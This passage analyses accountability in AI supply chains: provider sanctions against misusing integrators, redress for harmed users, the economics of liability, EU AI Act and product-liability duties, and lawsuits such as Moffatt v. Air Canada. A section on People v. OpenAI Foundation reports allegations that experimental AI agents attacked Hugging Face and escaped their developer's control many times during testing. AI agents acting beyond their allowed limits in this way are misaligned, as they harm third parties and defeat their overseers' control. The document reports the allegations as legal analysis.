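A provider that has confirmed misuse can choose from several responses.

| Sanction | What it does | Main weakness |
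|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the customer to fix the problem | The customer may ignore it |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of requests | Does little if one conversation is enough to cause harm |
| Loss of a feature | Removes image generation, for example, or access to the newest model | The customer can continue the misuse with what remains |
| Suspension | Stops service while the provider investigates | Also cuts off innocent users |
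| Termination | Ends the contract | The customer can return under another name |
| Referral to authorities | Brings in people who can search premises and prosecute | Exposes private conversations, possibly because of a false alarm |

The mildest effective sanction is usually best, and which sanction that is depends on the misuse. A rate limit would slow a spammer who needs to send thousands of messages, but it would not have helped with Kumma, where a single conversation could harm a child. A filter for sexual content would have suited Kumma better, without blocking its harmless conversations. Microsoft was similarly selective when it withdrew some Azure services from Israel's defence ministry and left others running.

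A provider may hesitate to act against an integrator because it could lose revenue. Integrators pay for every request, including the harmful ones, and an important customer may threaten to take all its business elsewhere. FoloToy was easy for OpenAI to suspend, because the small toymaker was probably worth little to OpenAI and keeping it as a customer would have brought more bad publicity. Mattel, which makes Barbie and announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, would be harder to suspend.

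Harm to innocent users is a better reason for restraint, and the amount of harm depends on the product. Losing a talking bear for a week does a child little harm, but a clinic that suddenly loses its record-keeping software may have to turn patients away. For such products, a provider should agree in advance on a way to block one user or switch off one function.

A suspended customer may switch to another model. Futurism had earlier reported that FoloToy's documentation offered a choice of models from more than 20 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company can also download an open-weight model and run it without an account that anyone could suspend. Suspending FoloToy still led the company to withdraw its whole range and review its safeguards. But if the bear now uses Coze, OpenAI can no longer see or influence what it tells children.

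Switching is harder for other integrators. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that a company may have to retrain staff, retest its product and rebuild parts of it. Suspension is therefore a much stronger threat against a company that has built its product around one model, but it also harms that company's customers more.

A provider may also depend on the partner it ought to punish, as CBP depended on the airlines. A model provider that rents computers from a cloud company and also sells its models through that company has a similar reason to be lenient if the cloud company is slow to act on misuse.

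Published figures do not show how much these pressures affect enforcement. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed, but not how many of those accounts belonged to integrators. OpenAI also does not separate out intermediaries in its count of more than 40 disrupted networks or in its child abuse reports. If providers published separate counts of warnings, suspensions and terminations for direct users and for intermediaries, outsiders could start to check whether large partners are treated more leniently.

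### What an affected person can ask for

Stopping a customer's misuse does not compensate the people it harmed. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four kinds of redress. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. For a parent whose child had a disturbing conversation with Kumma, these could mean switching off the bear, getting FoloToy to fix it, receiving a refund, and having providers check toymakers before giving them access.

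The parent can ask FoloToy for the fix and the refund, and can ask the shop that sold the bear to stop selling it. US law on children's online privacy also lets parents see and delete the personal information a company has collected from a young child. OpenAI has no contractual duty to the parent, but a complaint could lead it to investigate FoloToy. A cloud platform would be harder to approach, because the parent probably would not know it was involved. The parent might have to go to court to get compensation beyond a refund.

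The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the privacy law, can investigate companies but does not resolve individual complaints. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), a group of senators complained to the FTC that sellers of AI toys reveal little about how they collect, share and keep children's data. The senators cited PIRG's findings. By then the case had gone from a consumer group to the press, a model provider and Congress, and few parents could have taken it that far on their own.

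Hopkins and colleagues argue that redress requires somebody with the technical, financial and legal means to provide it, and parties who either agree to it or have no choice. They illustrate this with an imaginary hospital that uses one company's software to transcribe doctors' notes and another's to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription software worse at understanding certain accents. The sepsis predictions become less accurate, although the company that makes them has changed nothing.

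The hospital could switch to another sepsis product, but the problem might continue if the new product relied on the same faulty notes. If one company owned the whole chain, it could trace and repair the fault more easily, but it would have less reason to admit the mistake or pay for it. With many independent suppliers, the hospital would have more bargaining power, but perhaps nobody could find the cause. If a separate company ran the patient records system, it might notice that the notes and the predictions had deteriorated together.

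The paper recommends designing supply chains with redress in mind, including common standards and better ways to trace faults between companies. It also suggests that licensing or procurement rules could make companies share responsibility. These ideas are sensible, but they come from conceptual analysis, not interviews or real complaints, and they do not specify who must answer an injured person or by when. A procurement rule could fill that gap by requiring the deployer to accept every complaint, give the person a reference number and forward the details to the integrator within a fixed number of days. The person would then need to find only one company, and that company could not close the case by blaming a supplier.

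## Who is liable in law when a chain of companies causes harm

A person whose complaint is not resolved can sue, and a court then decides which company, if any, has to pay. Companies that expect to be held liable for a harm also have a reason to prevent it, even if they never go to court.

### The cheapest way to avoid a harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Suppose a small online pharmacy answers customers' questions about medicines with an assistant built on a rented language model. There is a 10 per cent chance that a wrong answer will injure a customer and cause a $1,000,000 loss. The model provider could halve that risk by adding a filter, at a cost of $20,000. The pharmacy could halve it by having a pharmacist check the answers, at a cost of $60,000. On Calabresi's principle,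 the provider should be liable because it can achieve the same reduction for less money.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Provider's filter | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Pharmacy's check | $60,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Both | $80,000 | 2.5% | $25,000 | $105,000 |

The filter is worth buying because it costs $20,000 and reduces the expected loss by $50,000. The check costs more than it saves, with or without the filter. So a provider liable for the whole loss would add the filter.

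A pharmacy that was liable and had plenty of money could get the same result by paying the provider to add the filter. Any price between $20,000 and $50,000 would leave both companies better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally in 1960 that if parties can bargain easily, they will settle on the efficient precaution wherever the law puts the liability. But a small pharmacy may not know that such a filter is possible, and a provider that offers take-it-or-leave-it terms won't negotiate.

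Liability also fails when the liable party cannot pay, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the contract puts all the liability on the pharmacy, which has assets of $30,000. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected cost is only $3,000 (a 10 per cent chance of losing $30,000). The filter would cost $20,000 and reduce that expected cost by only $1,500, so the pharmacy would not buy it. The provider has no liability and therefore no financial reason to add the filter. Neither company adds it, and an injured customer is left with $970,000 of the loss.

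Buying the filter at cost would be worthwhile for the pharmacy only if it had at least about $400,000 to lose. The law could instead require the pharmacy to carry insurance. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $100,000 without the filter and $50,000 with it, so the pharmacy would want the filter. It probably couldn't afford either premium, and so couldn't offer the assistant. That would be reasonable if the assistant was worth less to the pharmacy and its customers than the harm it was likely to cause.

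In real cases nobody knows the exact chance of harm. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff (1972) proposed that liability should fall on the party best placed to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and to act on the comparison. That test is harder to apply to an AI supply chain because the provider knows what a filter costs, while the pharmacy knows what its customers ask.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

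The AI Act sets duties for companies in advance and lets authorities fine those that breach them, but it does not give injured people compensation. For a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, most duties fall on what the Act calls the provider, which is usually the integrator. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the Act treats a language model as a building block, which becomes part of an AI system once somebody adds components such as a user interface. The Act therefore has a separate set of rules for models.

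| Company | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell integrators about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Integrator of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the system, make human oversight possible and assess compliance before sale | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
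| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | Same as for the integrator |

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough information to understand the model and meet their own duties. Providers of free, open-source models are mostly exempt unless the model is among the most capable. The duty covers information about the model in general, so a provider can meet it without learning what any particular integrator has built.

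The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also keeps systems already on the market when the rules start exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

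The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems built by the same company or corporate group as the model. When an integrator builds on someone else's model, a national authority normally supervises the system. An authority investigating a hiring tool built this way may need the AI Office's help to find out whether the fault lies in the model.

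### When an intermediary takes on the provider's duties

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not build. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the company only adds its name, a contract can assign the provider's duties differently.

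Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that uses an API to build a recruiting tool on a general-purpose AI system. The tool turns a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has chosen a high-risk purpose, even though it has not altered the underlying technology.

A deployer can also become the provider by changing a system or how it is used. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the vendor's original assessment did not cover these changes, the retailer would probably become the provider. Schnurr points out that vendors can influence this by choosing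 how many future changes to include in the original assessment. A broad assessment costs the vendor more but spares its customers from repeating it.

It is less clear whether an employer changes a system's purpose when a personnel officer asks a general office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' experience, then ranks the candidates by hand. Counting this as a change would turn many ordinary employers into providers, but excluding it could leave a system that influences hiring outside the high-risk rules. An AI agent might also start doing high-risk work as part of a broader task, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr, whose paper received support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, thinks the Commission needs to clarify who would be responsible.

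When an intermediary becomes the provider of an AI system, the original provider loses that status for that system but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher.

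The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. This exemption does not apply to a separate paragraph of Article 25, which requires anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access it will provide. But an integrator whose supplier has forbidden high-risk uses is in a poor position to ask for such an agreement. Parliament and the Council postponed the part of the Act that contains both duties, so most integrators cannot rely on them before December 2027.

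### Modifying a model, and the new ban on sexual deepfakes

An integrator may also fine-tune a rented or downloaded model, which means training it further. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, the integrator becomes the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵, so an integrator that fine-tunes it with 10²² calculations reaches only a thousandth of the threshold. If the integrator cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable models and a third of 10²³ for others. An integrator that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes.

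The threshold is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of fine-tuning could make a model much more likely to write phishing emails when asked. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure that smaller modifications comply. The original provider may not know about them, and the modifier is not legally the model's provider, so the documentation can become out of date without either company clearly breaking a rule.

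A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 assigns duties more precisely. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not market a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images, unless the system in the second case has reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such images.

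In explaining the ban, the Parliament and Council list filters, training the model to refuse, and abuse detection as possible safeguards. They add that a provider that keeps control of its system, for example through a web interface, could also be expected to follow up on misuse and report it. The duty to prevent misuse therefore grows with the company's ability to see and stop it. Because the ban applies to systems, it falls most directly on an integrator that builds an image generator on a rented model, but it also covers a model provider that offers its own image generator.

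### The Product Liability Directive

People injured in the EU can claim compensation under product liability law if they show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A new directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product.

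Suppose a toymaker starts selling a talking bear like Kumma in the EU in 2027, and a child is burned after following the bear's instructions for lighting a match. The toymaker is liable if the bear was defective. If the toymaker is outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer. The company that supplied the language model is also liable if a defect in the model made the bear defective. The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the bear's design or in the toymaker's instructions, for instance because the toymaker put a model meant for adults into a children's toy without adding filters.

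The family can claim the full amount from any liable company, and a company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others. Contracts between the companies cannot reduce what the family is owed. A toymaker can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small business that supplied defective software, but the family can still claim against that business.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that a court deciding whether a product is defective considers its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by updates they control, including updates they have authorised others to make. A toymaker that lets its supplier replace the model automatically therefore takes on the risk of a bad replacement.

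The directive makes evidence easier for claimants to get, which matters when only the companies can see how a system works. If a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can make the same presumption if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's high-risk requirements could serve this purpose, but they have been postponed, so many claimants will not be able to rely on them at first.

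The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A bank customer who lost money to a phishing email from the retailer's assistant could not claim under it, and neither could a job applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejected. They would have to rely on other law, most of it national. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

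### When a chatbot gives a customer the wrong answer

The clearest ruling against a deployer comes from Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, published on another page of the website, did not allow the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

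In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member understood it to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt could not have been expected to check one part of the airline's website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

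The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, so Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or trained its model. The tribunal reached its decision without hearing how the chatbot worked. The retailer in the shopping assistant's chain could expect similar treatment if its assistant promised refunds that the retailer did not give. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts, and it leaves open what the deployer could recover from its suppliers.

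### Claims against suppliers in US courts

The best-known US cases against suppliers have not reached a verdict. At an early stage, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim, so a ruling that the case can continue does not mean the defendant did anything wrong.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected each time. He sued Workday, the integrator, instead of the employers. Workday replied that it did not employ anyone for those jobs or decide whom to hire.

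In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. On the facts he alleged, employers had delegated to Workday's software the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by its own criteria. One rejection had arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied, which made it plausible that no person had reviewed the application. The judge rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

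She also considered what would happen if vendors could never be agents. A vendor might secretly design its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, and the law would not cover the vendor, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

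The lawsuit in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* reached further up the chain. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models before starting the company.

Under US product liability law, a component supplier can be liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's claim against Google as a component manufacturer proceed, because she had plausibly alleged that Google took part in integrating its models into the app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but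 not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no court will decide whether Google was liable to Garcia.

The participation test could discourage model providers from helping integrators, because helping a toymaker design safeguards for children counts as taking part in the integration, while selling access without asking questions may not. Courts could limit this problem by holding that a model with no reasonable safeguards is defective in itself.

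California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in a case that doesn't involve an intermediary. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

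California did not need a contract with OpenAI to bring *People v. OpenAI Foundation*, because it sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is asking for a court order against the alleged practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incidents openly and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A state could bring similar claims over misuse through an intermediary, but it would also have to prove that the model provider was responsible for what a customer did.

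| Case | Role of the main defendant | Outcome so far | Finding of liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Deployer | Tribunal ordered the airline to pay | Yes |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Integrator | Judge allowed the agent theory and a collective age claim to proceed | No |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Integrator and deployer, with Google as alleged component supplier | Judge allowed most claims to proceed; parties agreed to settle | No |
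| *People v. OpenAI Foundation* | Model provider | State filed its complaint | No |

### Blaming the AI

The California law AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents the kind of defence Air Canada appeared to make. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Its wording covers every company in the shopping assistant's chain.

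The law does not make any company in the chain automatically liable. The injured person still has to prove their case, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or should share the blame. An integrator can therefore still blame the model provider, but neither company can escape liability by blaming the model itself.

Foreseeability is likely to be the harder argument. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. They add that people are not automatically responsible for every failure of a machine they use, because liability also depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. Blycha and colleagues answer that the law requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. On that view, a company that knows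 AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions cannot excuse the next case by calling it unpredictable. This is the better argument for well-known failures, such as false answers about refunds, but it is less convincing when two companies' components interact in a way neither company had seen before.

The phishing victim faces further obstacles. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties have no relationship, and a stranger's crime can break the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable. The fraudster is clearly liable, but may be impossible to find.

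### What an indemnity means for the injured person

An indemnity binds only the companies that agreed to it, so an injured customer can still sue the model provider even if the pharmacy has promised to cover the provider's losses. If the provider loses, it must pay the customer and then try to recover the money from the pharmacy. A pharmacy worth $30,000 could repay little, so the provider would still have good reason to buy the $20,000 filter.

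An indemnity from a large deployer is worth much more to the provider than one from a small deployer. If a hospital chain can cover the whole loss, the provider loses most of its financial reason to add a safety filter, but the hospital gains a reason to request one, provided it knows what to ask for. The injured person can collect in either case if the law allows a claim against a company that can pay.

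An indemnity can still reduce what other victims recover. Suppose the provider pays one customer $1,000,000 and claims that sum from the pharmacy under an indemnity, while the pharmacy also owes a second customer $100,000. If the pharmacy goes bankrupt with $30,000 and its creditors share it in proportion to what they are owed, the second customer receives about $2,700. Without the provider's claim, that customer would have received $30,000. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring that injured people be paid before companies that claim under an indemnity.

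Caps on liability between companies can leave a harmed customer without full compensation. If the software firm that built the assistant owes the customer $1,000,000 but its contract lets it recover only $60,000 from the model provider, the firm may go bankrupt before it pays. The customer never agreed to the cap but could still lose money because of it, unless they can also sue the provider directly.

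### Upstream, downstream or joint liability

Who is liable matters most when one company is poor. Suppose a court finds the pharmacy 90 per cent to blame for the $1,000,000 loss and the model provider 10 per cent.

| Rule | Pharmacy pays | Provider pays | Customer's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer is liable | $30,000 | $0 | $970,000 |
| Each company pays its own share | $30,000 | $100,000 | $870,000 |
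| Both are jointly liable | $30,000 | $970,000 | $0 |
| Only the model provider is liable | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Making the model provider liable makes sense when one change to the model would prevent the harm for every customer. The provider can usually pay damages, and it can spread the cost across its customers by raising prices. But it does not know how each customer uses the model, and a deployer that never pays damages has little reason to be careful. If the pharmacy could prevent most errors by keeping its list of medicines up to date, the list would stay out of date if only the provider were liable. The provider might also respond by banning all medical uses, including good ones.

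A deployer chooses the purpose, knows the setting and deals with the people affected. Holding it liable is also convenient for customers, who can sue a company they already know, as in Moffatt. In theory, the deployer then passes the cost up the chain by demanding better products. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that this fails in hiring, where employers are legally responsible for algorithms they cannot inspect.

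New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to get an annual bias audit but places no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study in which only 5 per cent of employers had posted the required report. This suggests that putting the whole duty on deployers has revealed little about the software, though it does not show how many employers broke the law, because they have wide discretion to decide that their software is not covered. Blycha and colleagues, who propose a registration system for AI agents, argue that strict liability for deployers would discourage useful products if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

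Joint liability protects injured people best, because they don't have to work out which component failed or worry that one company is bankrupt. It also restores the provider's incentive to prevent harm. In the pharmacy example, the provider expects to pay $97,000 without the filter and $48,500 with it, so it buys the filter. If each company paid only its own share, the provider would expect to pay $10,000 without the filter and $5,000 with it, so it wouldn't buy the filter.

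The provider can reasonably object that it pays 97 per cent of the loss when it was 10 per cent to blame. It would probably protect itself by charging small customers more, demanding proof of insurance or refusing to serve them. As a compromise, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

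Joint liability is the best default for serious physical harm, where the injured person can least afford an unpaid judgment. The provider's objection is weaker in these cases because the provider can require a customer to have insurance before giving it access, whereas the injured person cannot. For smaller losses, such as a refund that an assistant wrongly promised, making only the deployer liable is cheaper and usually enough, since most retailers can pay a few hundred dollars. Neither rule would help the phishing victim much unless the law also recognised a claim for the lost money.
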